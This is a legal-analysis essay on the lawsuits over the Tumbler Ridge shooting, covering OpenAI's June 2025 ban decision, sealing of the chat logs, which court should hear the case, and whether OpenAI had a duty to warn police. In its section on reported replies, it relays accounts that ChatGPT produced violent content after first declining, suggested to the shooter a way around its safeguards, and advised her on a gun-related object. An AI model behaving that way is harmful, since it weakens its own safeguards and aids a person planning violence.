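Much more is publicly known about what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter than about what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025. This is awkward for the province because its main claim is about OpenAI's decision that month, and only what the reviewers could have read by then is relevant to it. The province can support its claim that ChatGPT was unsafe with replies from any month in either of the shooter's accounts.

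Nearly everything publicly known about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT is second-hand. It comes from a few OpenAI statements, some OpenAI employees who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, two reports published in the autumn by the US magazine *Mother Jones*, and allegations in the plaintiffs' complaints. The complete chat logs remain sealed.

| Source | First account | Second account | ChatGPT's replies | Who could check it |
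|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements | Broke the usage policy | Found only after the attack | Many refusals, and suggestions to seek help | The plaintiffs, against the logs |
| Employees in the *Wall Street Journal* | Scenarios of gun violence | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | OpenAI now, the plaintiffs in discovery |
| *Mother Jones*, September | Violent content, hard to date | The shooter told ChatGPT about the ban | Some refusals, some harmful answers | Anyone with the logs |
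| *Mother Jones*, November | Unclear which account | Unclear which account | Praise and advice about a gun-related object | Anyone with the logs |
| Original complaints | Reviewers saw a credible threat | The shooter planned the attack there | ChatGPT validated users in crisis | The plaintiffs, in discovery |
| Complete logs | Full text | Full text | Full text | The court and the parties |

### What the reviewers could read in June 2025

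OpenAI has said little about the shooter's first account. In 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, the company's phrase about misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" reads like a conclusion about the shooter. Bloomberg, however, reported similar words as a description of what OpenAI's scanning systems look for in general. If Bloomberg's version is accurate, OpenAI has admitted only that the account was flagged and that it violated policy.

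The *Journal*'s sources said that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence, and Mother Jones (2026) called the flagged activity "extensive" in an April article. The reviewers were therefore probably looking at a pattern, which is harder to dismiss than a single message. But "scenarios" could mean a short story, a fantasy about a real school or an actual plan, and the *Journal*'s account, as other outlets relay it, includes no target, date or quoted line that would show which.

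According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". The words "against real people" would mean the investigators had considered whether the conversations were fiction and decided they weren't. But the plaintiffs did not witness the review, and they made this claim before anyone had published the conversations. One of the September complaints attributes the final decision to Chris Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", a phrase US lawyers use for something a client believes but cannot vouch for personally.

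*Mother Jones* has reported much worse material, but most of it can't safely be dated to June 2025. The magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, has described graphic images that the shooter uploaded and long fantasies about mass killing, but the available summaries of his work don't sort these by account or date. If she uploaded the images before the ban, the reviewers may have seen them, which would make the province's case for a duty to warn a good deal stronger. Images uploaded that autumn would have no bearing on the June decision.

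Even the complete logs would not fully settle the matter. They would show what the first account contained but not which parts of it the reviewers opened. Someone handling an automated flag might see only the flagged messages with a little context, or might read the user's whole history. Ann O'Leary wrote that the company had decided "based on what we could see", in the version carried by Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, and the published passages don't explain how much that was. OpenAI's internal records should contain the answer. (If the reviewers stopped at an excerpt, the plaintiffs could argue that careful reviewers would have read on.)

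### What ChatGPT reportedly wrote

Follman's first report, published on 24 September, three days after the province sued, was the first public description of what the two accounts contained. He told the Canadian broadcaster CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

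Follman reported that the shooter discussed weapons with ChatGPT, wrote at length about mass killing and talked about becoming notorious for it. Some of the images she uploaded showed self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused or pushed back, but it also produced violent content, including some that it had at first declined to write. According to Follman, it also suggested to her a way to get around its safeguards. Her last exchanges with it, on the day of the attack, were about school shootings. This seems at odds with OpenAI's point that her use had fallen by more than 90 percent, though both can be true.

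Follman reported that the shooter, logged in to her second account, told ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged it. This may be more useful to the province than the more lurid details. If the report is right, a banned user told the company's own product in writing that she had been banned. People who come back under a new name and hide their past are hard to catch, but this user apparently wasn't hiding hers from the chatbot. OpenAI can fairly answer that software processing a message is different from an employee reading it, and that no company could have staff read everything its users type. The province would then ask why the company's automated systems didn't check for something so obvious.

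Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but he told CTV that the company had declined to answer any of his questions about this reporting. OpenAI has said that it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting, which leaves open whether its systems had flagged it. A system could have flagged the new conversations without anyone reading them, or a reviewer could have read them without realising that OpenAI had banned the same person before. A flag would mean that OpenAI had another chance to act after June 2025, perhaps much closer to the attack.

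In the second *Mother Jones* report, published in November, Follman quoted several unnamed sources and reported that ChatGPT had complimented the shooter on a gun-related object she had made and had later given her advice about it, according to The Canadian Press. Because the object was real, this would be a different kind of failure from playing along with a violent fantasy, and ChatGPT's replies, at least in that exchange, would be harder to defend as help with fiction. Whether such replies make the product defective is a separate legal question.

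Corley's December ruling said that the shooter had described herself as a minor and that ChatGPT "allegedly responded to prompts requesting violent sexualized fantasies". Corley stated the first as fact and the second as an allegation, but a ruling on secrecy settles neither for a trial. The shooter was 18 when she died, so she may well have been a minor in June 2025.

### How far to trust the published excerpts

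Follman's reports are better evidence than most anonymous leaks because he read a large part of the logs himself, but the exchanges he reported may not be representative. The September article does not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted, so readers can't tell whether those sources had a stake in the lawsuits. Someone who wanted to hurt OpenAI could have passed on only the worst exchanges, and even a fair-minded journalist, given thousands of messages, will choose the alarming ones.

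It seems unlikely that the published quotations were invented. OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but the reports of its motion to dismiss don't mention any claim that the conversations are fake. Corley, who had the complete logs in her court's file, wrote that many of the communications were already publicly known through media coverage. Her remark doesn't confirm each quotation, but it would be an odd one to make if the coverage bore no resemblance to the logs.

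Politicians' reactions add little evidence. B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma said she was shocked by the September article, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). In November, shortly before leaving the post, she called the new details "deeply disturbing", according to The Canadian Press' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

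### The fight over the logs

Before suing, the province asked OpenAI for the chat records, and OpenAI refused. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma said on 21 September, according to Weichel. In a brief statement that day, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the victims and said it was committed to working with governments and police, but did not mention the records.

OpenAI's refusal was fairly ordinary, since the province had announced in July that it was hiring lawyers, and companies rarely volunteer documents to someone preparing to sue them. OpenAI had also given the second account to the RCMP months earlier, so it was not keeping those conversations from the people investigating the killings. But the refusal meant the province had to allege that the conversations were alarming enough to warrant a call to the police without being able to quote them.

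By about the start of November, the plaintiffs had the logs and were using them in amended complaints and in written arguments against moving the cases to Canada. (This date is inferred from Corley's remark on 3 December that the sealing requests had been pending for more than a month.) The coverage doesn't explain how the plaintiffs got the logs. OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep the conversations sealed, including the passages the plaintiffs had quoted.

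Their reasons were the RCMP's open investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act. Corley found that none outweighed the "general history of access" to court records and the public policies favouring disclosure.

The argument about the investigation was weak because the RCMP had not told the court that publication threatened its work, though it could have. Corley dismissed the privacy argument as a "vague reference" to provincial law, and noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had "asserted any privacy interest". The shooter could not assert one, but relatives or people she had mentioned could have done so, and OpenAI could have said which provision it was relying on.

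The argument from the Stored Communications Act matters most outside this case. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to restrict when companies that carry or store other people's messages may disclose the contents. When a patient emails a doctor, for example, the email provider only carries the message, and it generally can't give the contents to an outsider unless the patient or the doctor consents. It is much less clear how the Act applies to ChatGPT, where the user's messages go to OpenAI's own software rather than to another person. OpenAI may be more like the doctor than the email provider, in which case it could consent to disclosure as the recipient of the messages.

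Corley found that OpenAI had not shown either that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company is unable to consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny. Her ruling rests on OpenAI's failure to meet its burden of persuasion, so it doesn't establish that the Act never protects conversations with chatbots. Another company might argue the point better, and other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision. But if her doubts are right, the Act gives people less protection for what they type into ChatGPT than for what they send by email, and many users probably assume the opposite.

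Corley also called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" when so many of the conversations had already appeared in the press. Follman's reporting, despite its limits as evidence, therefore helped to open the court file.

### What the ruling opened and what stays sealed

At the plaintiffs' request, Corley allowed redactions of the passages on making weapons and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She identified one such name in the province's complaint. The plaintiffs also asked her to black out "potential minor sexual content". She refused, and ordered more disclosure on that point than either side wanted, because those exchanges bear on what she sees as a central issue in the cases.

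Her order directed the plaintiffs to put their amended complaints and written arguments on the public record on 8 December. A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss was released on 7 December. The company had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). This gap explains why some outlets dated the motion to November and others to December. The IT之家 article appeared before the plaintiffs' papers were due, so OpenAI chose the excerpts it reports from the newly opened file.

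Accounts differ on how much of the complete logs the order keeps sealed. The Canadian Press reported that only the conversations about weapons and explosives would be withheld. Bot Mutiny, a blog that links to the order itself, reported that the entire exhibit containing the logs stays sealed for now. It said the parties had 7 days to confer and 14 days to file a combined sealing motion, while The Canadian Press reported 14 days for the meeting. The blog's account is probably better, because it distinguishes the exhibit from the court papers that quote it. On its timetable, the parties had until 17 December to file, and Corley would have to rule after that.

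Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had asked to join the case to argue for unsealing the records. Corley denied the request as moot because her ruling had made it unnecessary. A news organisation could try again if the parties propose to hide large parts of the exhibit.

Two public bodies in Canada can examine the conversations separately from the lawsuits. The RCMP was already going through the shooter's devices and online activity in February, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a notice on a Maryland state website. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that the chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has ordered an inquest that will look at the part AI played in the events before the shooting. An inquest is a public hearing with witnesses and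 a jury, and it cannot find anyone legally at fault. It could produce evidence even if OpenAI settled the lawsuits before discovery, but a coroner in British Columbia would have trouble forcing the company's employees in San Francisco to testify.

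## Whether the case belongs in California or British Columbia

OpenAI has asked Judge Corley to dismiss the private suits so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. She can rule on that request first, and if she grants it, she may never have to decide what the chats show or whether OpenAI should have called the police. By early December 2026 she had not ruled, and none of the coverage included a hearing date.

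The San Francisco court clearly has power over OpenAI, because plaintiffs can always sue a company where it is headquartered. OpenAI relies instead on forum non conveniens (Latin for "inconvenient forum"), a doctrine that lets a court with jurisdiction decline a case because a court elsewhere is clearly better placed to hear it. OpenAI first made this request in the families' lawsuits, before the province sued. If it succeeds there, it will presumably seek the same result against the province, and most of the same reasoning would apply.

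### The test from *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*

US federal courts take the modern test from *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision. A small plane had crashed in Scotland, killing the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. The passengers' legal representative sued the plane's and propellers' American makers in the United States, and admitted suing there because US law was more generous. The Court held that the trial judge was entitled to dismiss the case in favour of the Scottish courts.

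Under this test, the defendant must show that an adequate court exists elsewhere. The judge then weighs private and public factors. The private factors, which concern the people in the lawsuit, include where the witnesses and documents are and whether the court can compel reluctant witnesses to testify. The public factors include each place's interest in the dispute, the burden on local courts and jurors, and whether the judge would have to apply foreign law.

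Plaintiffs normally get to choose where they sue, so the judge starts out favoring their choice. Judges give that choice the most weight when Americans sue at home, where a trial is presumably convenient for them, and less when the plaintiffs come from abroad, as nearly everyone suing over Tumbler Ridge does.

The table sets out what the two sides have argued on each point, as MLex, Weichel and McIntyre reported it.

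| Part of the test | OpenAI | The plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate court elsewhere | British Columbia's courts are the best ones for these issues | Some families could recover little more than funeral costs there |
| Witnesses and documents | The police, care providers, school officials and records are in British Columbia | Nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California |
| Power to compel evidence | A California court cannot summon the Canadian witnesses | No reply reported |
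| Local interest | British Columbia's interest far outweighs California's | OpenAI decided in California not to call the police (the province's argument) |
| Governing law | The cases raise significant issues of British Columbia law | No reply reported |

### Whether British Columbia's courts are adequate

OpenAI should win this point. Under *Piper*, a less generous foreign law usually counts for little. It counts heavily only when the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to "no remedy at all", and a recovery of "little more than funeral costs" doesn't meet that standard.

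The federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind Corley, applies a very low standard when deciding whether a foreign court is an adequate alternative. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), it upheld the dismissal of a suit by New Zealanders over a plane crash in their country, even though New Zealand bars most lawsuits over accidental injury and compensates victims from a public scheme instead. British Columbia, by contrast, allows negligence suits, and the Gebalas had started one there.

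OpenAI would have to submit to the Canadian court, and Corley could make that a condition of any dismissal. She could also require the company to produce documents there and to pay any final judgment. The plaintiffs will probably ask for such conditions if they expect to lose.

*Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court* is a rather close precedent in state law. A mountain biker from British Columbia was injured in Canada and sued Fox, a California maker of bicycle parts, in a California court. Fox agreed to accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts, and a state appeals court ordered the trial judge, who had refused to dismiss or pause the case, to reconsider, according to Justia's summary. The appeals court wrote that a foreign plaintiff's choice of court "is entitled to less deference". The decision doesn't bind Corley, who has to follow federal law on this question. It also differs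 in an important way, because the biker already had a lawsuit under way in Vancouver against other defendants.

### Where the evidence is

Both sides are right about where their preferred witnesses live. The disagreement is really about which question will take up most of the trial.

If the trial is mainly about whether OpenAI was careless, the important witnesses are the reviewers, the people who turned down a referral and the engineers who built ChatGPT. The plaintiffs make this argument about the reviewers in their 5 November filing. OpenAI's argument is much stronger if the main question is whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, because the important witnesses would then be RCMP officers and the people who knew or treated the shooter. Judges are supposed to consider how much each witness matters, not just count them.

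Corley's ruling on the chat logs gives weak support for hearing the case in California. She described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue in the cases, and the best witnesses on that subject work for OpenAI. But she was deciding what the public could read, and she may weigh the factors differently when she decides where the case should be heard.

OpenAI is right about the difficulty of compelling witnesses, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. A US federal court can ask a court in British Columbia to have a witness questioned there, and Canadian courts usually cooperate. The process is slow, and jurors would probably watch a recording instead of seeing the witness in person. A Canadian court would have a similar problem with former OpenAI employees in California.

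The argument is even weaker against the public bodies that are suing. The province and the local school district are parties, so Corley can order them to hand over records and produce their officials. For example, OpenAI may need testimony from a provincial mental health official, and the province could hardly refuse to send that official to California after suing there.

The RCMP is a harder problem for the plaintiffs because OpenAI probably couldn't bring Canada into the California cases to share the blame, whereas it could at least try in British Columbia. The RCMP is a federal force, and foreign governments are mostly immune from lawsuits in US courts. The US Supreme Court gave weight to the same difficulty in *Piper*, where the American manufacturers could not bring the plane's Scottish operator and the pilot's estate into the US lawsuit.

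### Whose dispute it is

In the motion that MLex quoted, OpenAI says California has a "generalized interest" in claims against companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state". It adds that the lawsuits will overlap with Canada's examination of its "own institutions and policy choices".

The second point is a good one, because Canadians have more reason than Californians to care how the RCMP, the schools and the mental health system dealt with the shooter. But the description of California's interest is too dismissive. The province says the wrong, the decision not to call, took place in California, so the location of OpenAI's headquarters isn't incidental, as it would be if the company had merely sold something that someone misused abroad. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), the appeals court reversed the dismissal of a suit by Indigenous Peruvians over pollution in Peru,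 partly because California has a real interest in giving people a place to sue when its companies harm them.

The motion looks close. OpenAI has the better argument on whether British Columbia's courts are an adequate alternative and on how much weight a foreign plaintiff's choice of court deserves, while the plaintiffs have the better argument about where the main alleged wrong took place. Trial judges have wide discretion on forum non conveniens, so an appeals court might well uphold either result.

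### What the choice of court is worth

John Rice, the families' Vancouver lawyer, openly told Mach (2026), in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, that they sued in California because the damages available in British Columbia are "massively dwarfed" by those in California. iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026) had also reported the families' reasons on the day they filed. Admitting this won't defeat their case, but under *Piper*, wanting a more generous law counts for little in their favour.

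The best-known difference is Canada's cap on damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set it at C$100,000 in 1978 in *Andrews v. Grand & Toy*, a case about a young man left quadriplegic by a traffic accident, and two companion cases. Adjusted for inflation, it was about C$475,000 in July 2026, Mach reported. Rice says it would apply even to injuries as severe as Maya Gebala's. It doesn't limit what she could recover for lifelong care or lost earnings, so her total award in Canada could be many times the cap. California generally has no such cap outside medical malpractice.

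Parents whose children died have more to lose from a move. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mostly replaces the financial support the dead person would have provided, and a 12-year-old provides none. Rice told Mach that such parents can recover "almost nothing". California also compensates them for the loss of their child's love and companionship.

Punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, are the other large difference. Mach gives C$1.5 million as the largest punitive award in a Canadian civil claim. Rice says even ten times that sum would mean little to a company that had raised more than US$100 billion in its latest funding round. The C$1.5 million figure seems to leave out Quebec, where a judge ordered tobacco companies to pay about C$131 million in punitive damages in 2015, in a class action under the province's own civil law. An award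 of that size is still unlikely in an ordinary British Columbia negligence case.

California's advantage has limits too. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and California doesn't allow them in wrongful death claims, so the victim's estate has to seek them in a separate claim.

A jury would be easier to get in San Francisco, where the US Constitution guarantees one for most damages claims in federal court. Civil juries are uncommon in British Columbia, and a judge there can refuse one if the issues are too complex. In its motion, OpenAI praises the province's "courts and jurors", but a jury might never hear the cases if they moved there.

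Plaintiffs could also question more of OpenAI's staff under US rules. Each side in a federal case can normally question ten people under oath before trial, for up to seven hours each. In British Columbia, a party suing a company normally gets seven hours with one representative and needs the judge's permission to question other witnesses. The plaintiffs mainly allege that executives overruled reviewers, so they would want to question both groups.

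Much of this matters less to the province than to the families, because neither the cap nor the Family Compensation Act applies to the province's claim to recover public spending. The province has more to gain from the wider questioning and from an order that a California court can enforce.

California's courts will usually enforce a Canadian judgment for money, but a Canadian order to change how ChatGPT's safety team works would be much harder to enforce there. For example, a British Columbia court ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017. Later that year, a judge of the federal court where the province is now suing barred enforcement of the order in the United States.

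### A government that avoids its own courts

It looks odd for a government to sue in a foreign court over the deaths of its own schoolchildren. Doing so also creates a legal difficulty, because British Columbia can hardly tell Corley that its own courts are inadequate. If the Family Compensation Act gives bereaved parents too little, the province's legislature can change it.

A US court can dismiss a foreign government's lawsuit even when the defendant is American. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India's government sued the American company Union Carbide in New York and argued that Indian courts were not equipped for such a case. The judge disagreed and dismissed the case in 1986, and it went to India. British Columbia has a better argument than India did that the central decision was made in the United States, because Union Carbide's Indian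 subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant and most of the evidence about running it was in India.

British Columbia's choice of California also weakens OpenAI's argument that the province's interest in the case is too strong for a California court to hear it, because the province's elected government is asking that court to hear its own claim. Corley showed some impatience with a similar argument in her ruling on the chat logs, when OpenAI relied on Canadian interests that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to protect.

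She shouldn't treat the government's preference as decisive. The province wants money from this case, and plaintiffs tend to see the public interest as matching their own interests. It may also prefer to face awkward questions about its own institutions far from its voters.

### OpenAI's opposite position in Ontario

While asking Corley to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, OpenAI was trying to keep another case out of Canada. Several Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario in 2024, alleging that it had copied their work to train its models. (One of them is The Canadian Press, whose reporters have supplied many of the public details about the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.)

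OpenAI argued that the Ontario court had no jurisdiction, and that the United States was in any case the more appropriate place. It lost on both points in 2025, according to *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* by Jilesen, Halwani and colleagues (2025), who represent the publishers. The judge found that several OpenAI companies did business in Ontario by collecting data from websites, learning from users' prompts, advertising and making contracts there. On forum non conveniens, OpenAI had to show that a US court was clearly more appropriate, but the judge held that Ontario was the better place.

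The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman noted that the judge let four of the ten OpenAI defendants out of the case. He criticised the judge for relying on purely online activity without discussing later Supreme Court of Canada decisions that, in Sookman's reading, require a physical presence. The Ontario Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

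OpenAI's two positions don't conflict in law, though they sit awkwardly together. The right forum depends on the events in each case, and a company can accept a foreign court's power over one dispute without accepting it for all. US courts sometimes stop a party from reversing its position, mainly when it won an earlier case by arguing the opposite. OpenAI lost in Ontario, so the plaintiffs probably can't use that rule here.

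OpenAI's defeat in Ontario may even help it in San Francisco. The Ontario courts confirmed that a Canadian court can hear a serious claim against the company, and OpenAI has to show, among other things, that a court in British Columbia can do the same.

The reversal makes it hard to believe that convenience is OpenAI's main concern. US copyright law has a broad fair use defence that Canada lacks, and Canadian damages for death and injury are lower. In each dispute, OpenAI has preferred the country where it probably stands to lose less. Its opponents have likewise preferred the country where they probably stand to gain more. The publishers want a Canadian court, while the Tumbler Ridge families left a Canadian court for an American one.

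Canadian judges also accept arguments like OpenAI's when the facts are strong enough. Polyzogopoulos's (2026) *Court of Appeal Summaries* describes an April ruling in which Ontario's top court upheld a refusal to hear claims of abuse and torture at a Tanzanian mine owned by a subsidiary of Barrick Gold. Important witnesses were in Tanzania, and an Ontario court couldn't compel them to testify. But the judges also thought Ontario had little connection to the dispute. It is hard to say the same of California in British Columbia's case, since OpenAI's staff made their decision there.

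### Which law would apply

Having the case heard in California would not guarantee the families damages under California law. A federal judge in San Francisco can apply British Columbia's law, and must use California's choice-of-law rules to decide whether to do so.

Under those rules, the judge asks whether the two places' laws differ on the issue at hand. If they do, she considers whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts. If both do, she applies the law of the place whose policy would suffer more from being set aside. California's courts call this last step "comparative impairment". They go through the test issue by issue, so Corley could apply California law to OpenAI's duty of care and British Columbia law to damages. (Whether the two places differ on duty or defective products is a separate question.)

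The families' best precedent on damages is *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A Mexican man died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law limited what his widow and children could recover. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the limit, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting California defendants from a large award. The families can argue that Canada likewise has no interest in applying its damages cap to protect a San Francisco company.

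OpenAI can answer with *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which the same court applied an Oklahoma time limit that defeated a claim over asbestos exposure there. The court held that Oklahoma had an interest in limiting the liability of companies that did business in the state, including out-of-state companies. OpenAI does business in British Columbia, and the deaths and injuries happened there. The families would reply that the careless conduct in *McCann* allegedly took place in Oklahoma, whereas OpenAI made its decision in California. That reply should be strongest on punitive damages, since California has an obvious interest in deterring misconduct by its own companies.

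A court in British Columbia would have much less freedom to choose which law applies. Canadian courts generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which can be the place of the injury when the act that caused it happened elsewhere. Even if the judge decided that California law governed the claim, the cap might still apply. In *Somers v. Fournier* (2002), Ontario's Court of Appeal treated the cap as a rule of Canadian procedure and applied it to a car accident in New York.

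## Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the police

The plaintiffs don't appear to be relying on any statute that required OpenAI to report the shooter. They need Judge Corley to find the duty in earlier court decisions, none of which involves a chatbot company and a violent user. If she applies California law, she has to predict what the California Supreme Court would hold. She can't ask that court, because it accepts such questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges.

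Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Courts read this as covering dangers a person helps create. That reading allows the rule OpenAI relies on, that people usually have no duty to protect others from someone else's crime.

OpenAI's liability therefore depends largely on whether the alleged wrong is an omission or an act. Failing to call the RCMP is an omission, so the plaintiffs need an exception to the usual rule against liability for omissions before they can sue over it. Section 1714 may directly cover ChatGPT's messages to the shooter, which are conduct, if they made her more dangerous. The province's case is mostly about the failure to call, which is the harder kind of claim.

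### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. About two months later Poddar killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

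In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tarasoff's parents sue. It held that when therapists determine, or should have determined under the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Reasonable care could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff, but his special relationship with his patient, Poddar, was enough to create this duty.

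*Tarasoff* is useful to the plaintiffs because its facts resemble their account, in which the shooter revealed violent thoughts in private, people whose job was to assess them saw a real danger, and somebody more senior stopped them from acting. An awkward difference is that the psychologist in *Tarasoff* did call the police, as the province says OpenAI should have done, but Tarasoff was still killed.

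According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replies that it does not have a therapist's duty, which it says arises from a "serious threat against a readily identifiable person". OpenAI is making two separate objections, one about what kind of company it is and one about whom the shooter threatened.

On the first point, the plaintiffs can argue that a licence shouldn't matter. Some people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a therapist or nobody, and OpenAI, unlike most companies that store private messages, had people assess what this user wrote. But the court in *Tarasoff* relied on therapists' professional standards for judging dangerousness, and chatbot companies have no settled equivalent. A therapist also meets the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the text. A judge could still extend the duty by analogy, but that would go beyond what *Tarasoff*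 decided.

### A threat without a named victim

The second objection is probably more dangerous for the plaintiffs, because it would be a good one even if OpenAI were a therapist.

In 1985 California's legislature restricted the *Tarasoff* duty. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect people from a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat meets the duty.

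The section covers only psychotherapists, so OpenAI can't use it as a defense. But OpenAI can argue that a court shouldn't impose a wider duty on a software company than the legislature was willing to impose on people with clinical training, and that argument is hard to answer.

*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is worse for the plaintiffs. A young offender in the county's custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, but did not say which child. The county let him go home to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, the neighbourhood's parents or the offender's mother. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn any of them, because the offender had made a general threat against a large group of possible victims.

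The county knew about an explicit threat, had the offender in custody and chose to release him. OpenAI had much less control over the shooter, so if the county had no duty to tell the police, OpenAI arguably had none either.

One answer is that the court was partly worried about burdening programmes for releasing and rehabilitating offenders, and OpenAI runs nothing similar. The court also thought that general warnings would do little good, since a neighbourhood can't do much about an unspecified threat. A report that gives police a user's name and conversations is more useful, because officers can visit the person. This is a fair distinction, but the parents in *Thompson* also complained about the failure to tell the police, and they lost on that too.

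The plaintiffs might do better by arguing that the victims were identifiable. The statute allows for several victims, and the court in *Tarasoff* recognised that "a moment's reflection" may reveal a victim whom the patient hasn't named. If the shooter wrote about attacking her old school, the potential victims were the people in a small town's only secondary school, a far smaller group than the children of an Alameda County neighbourhood. But nothing published so far shows that she had mentioned a particular school by June 2025. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers saw a threat to "real people", but that allegation doesn't specify which people. Corley already has the first account's logs, which could strengthen or badly weaken this argument.

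### Control over the shooter

The modern California test comes from *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three teenage athletes had sued the sport's national body and the US Olympic Committee over sexual abuse by their coach. The California Supreme Court held that a judge has to take two steps:

1. The judge asks whether a special relationship, or some other recognised circumstance, gives the defendant a duty to protect the plaintiff.
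2. If so, the judge considers whether policy reasons justify limiting or refusing that duty. The usual list of reasons comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who cut his hand on a broken tap.

A plaintiff can't skip the first step. Before *Brown*, some courts had used the *Rowland* factors to create a duty where no special relationship existed. Now courts can use them only to remove a duty. OpenAI would therefore win on the omission claim if the plaintiffs failed at the first step, however foreseeable the attack was and however easy it would have been to call the police.

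A special relationship can be with the victim, who then has a right to expect protection, or with the dangerous person, whom the defendant has some ability to control. The people of Tumbler Ridge had no relationship of the first kind with OpenAI, which distinguishes their case from *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), in which a UCLA student stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory. The plaintiffs here could point to the university's knowledge of the attacker's delusions and its team for assessing threats, but the court found a duty because universities have a special relationship with their enrolled students, who depend on them for a safe classroom.

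That leaves OpenAI's relationship with the shooter as a possible basis for a duty. In *Brown*, the appeals court allowed the claim against USA Taekwondo, which could bar the coach from competitions, but rejected the one against the Olympic Committee, which had no such control over him. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment. The plaintiffs can compare OpenAI to USA Taekwondo because OpenAI set the rules for using ChatGPT, checked whether the shooter was following them and banned her when she wasn't.

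I don't think this comparison helps the plaintiffs much by itself. Banning a coach from competitions cuts off his access to the athletes he might abuse, but banning someone from ChatGPT doesn't cut off her access to a school. OpenAI had imperfect control over the shooter's account and none over the shooter herself. The plaintiffs' best response is that therapists can't really control their outpatients either, yet California still imposes a duty on therapists. That response relies on *Tarasoff*, so the plaintiffs again face the problem of the unnamed victim.

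The argument that the shooter depended on ChatGPT emotionally also supports a duty to her more than a duty to strangers. If she was a distressed minor who confided in it, that may help to show that OpenAI owed her some care.

### One phone call, or a rule for every chatbot company

If Corley finds a special relationship, the next step is to apply the *Rowland* factors. The table shows how each side could use them, based on the facts alleged or admitted so far.

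| *Rowland* factor | In favour of a duty | Against a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of the harm | OpenAI's reviewers allegedly saw a credible threat | Most people who write about violence never attack anyone |
| Certainty that the plaintiffs suffered harm | Deaths and serious injuries | Little to say |
| Closeness of the connection | The shooter allegedly planned the attack with ChatGPT | She committed the crime herself, eight months after the review |
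| Moral blame | Executives allegedly overruled safety staff | The staff faced a difficult judgment under uncertainty |
| Preventing future harm | Companies would have a reason to act on what they find | Companies might decide to look for less |
| Burden and effects on the community | A call is cheap | Many calls are not, and users lose privacy |
| Insurance | OpenAI can spread the cost | Insurers may avoid a risk they can't yet price |

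California judges are supposed to consider these factors for a whole category of cases rather than for the one in front of them. Corley would therefore have to decide whether companies in OpenAI's position should generally owe a duty, and much of the argument would be about how to define that position.

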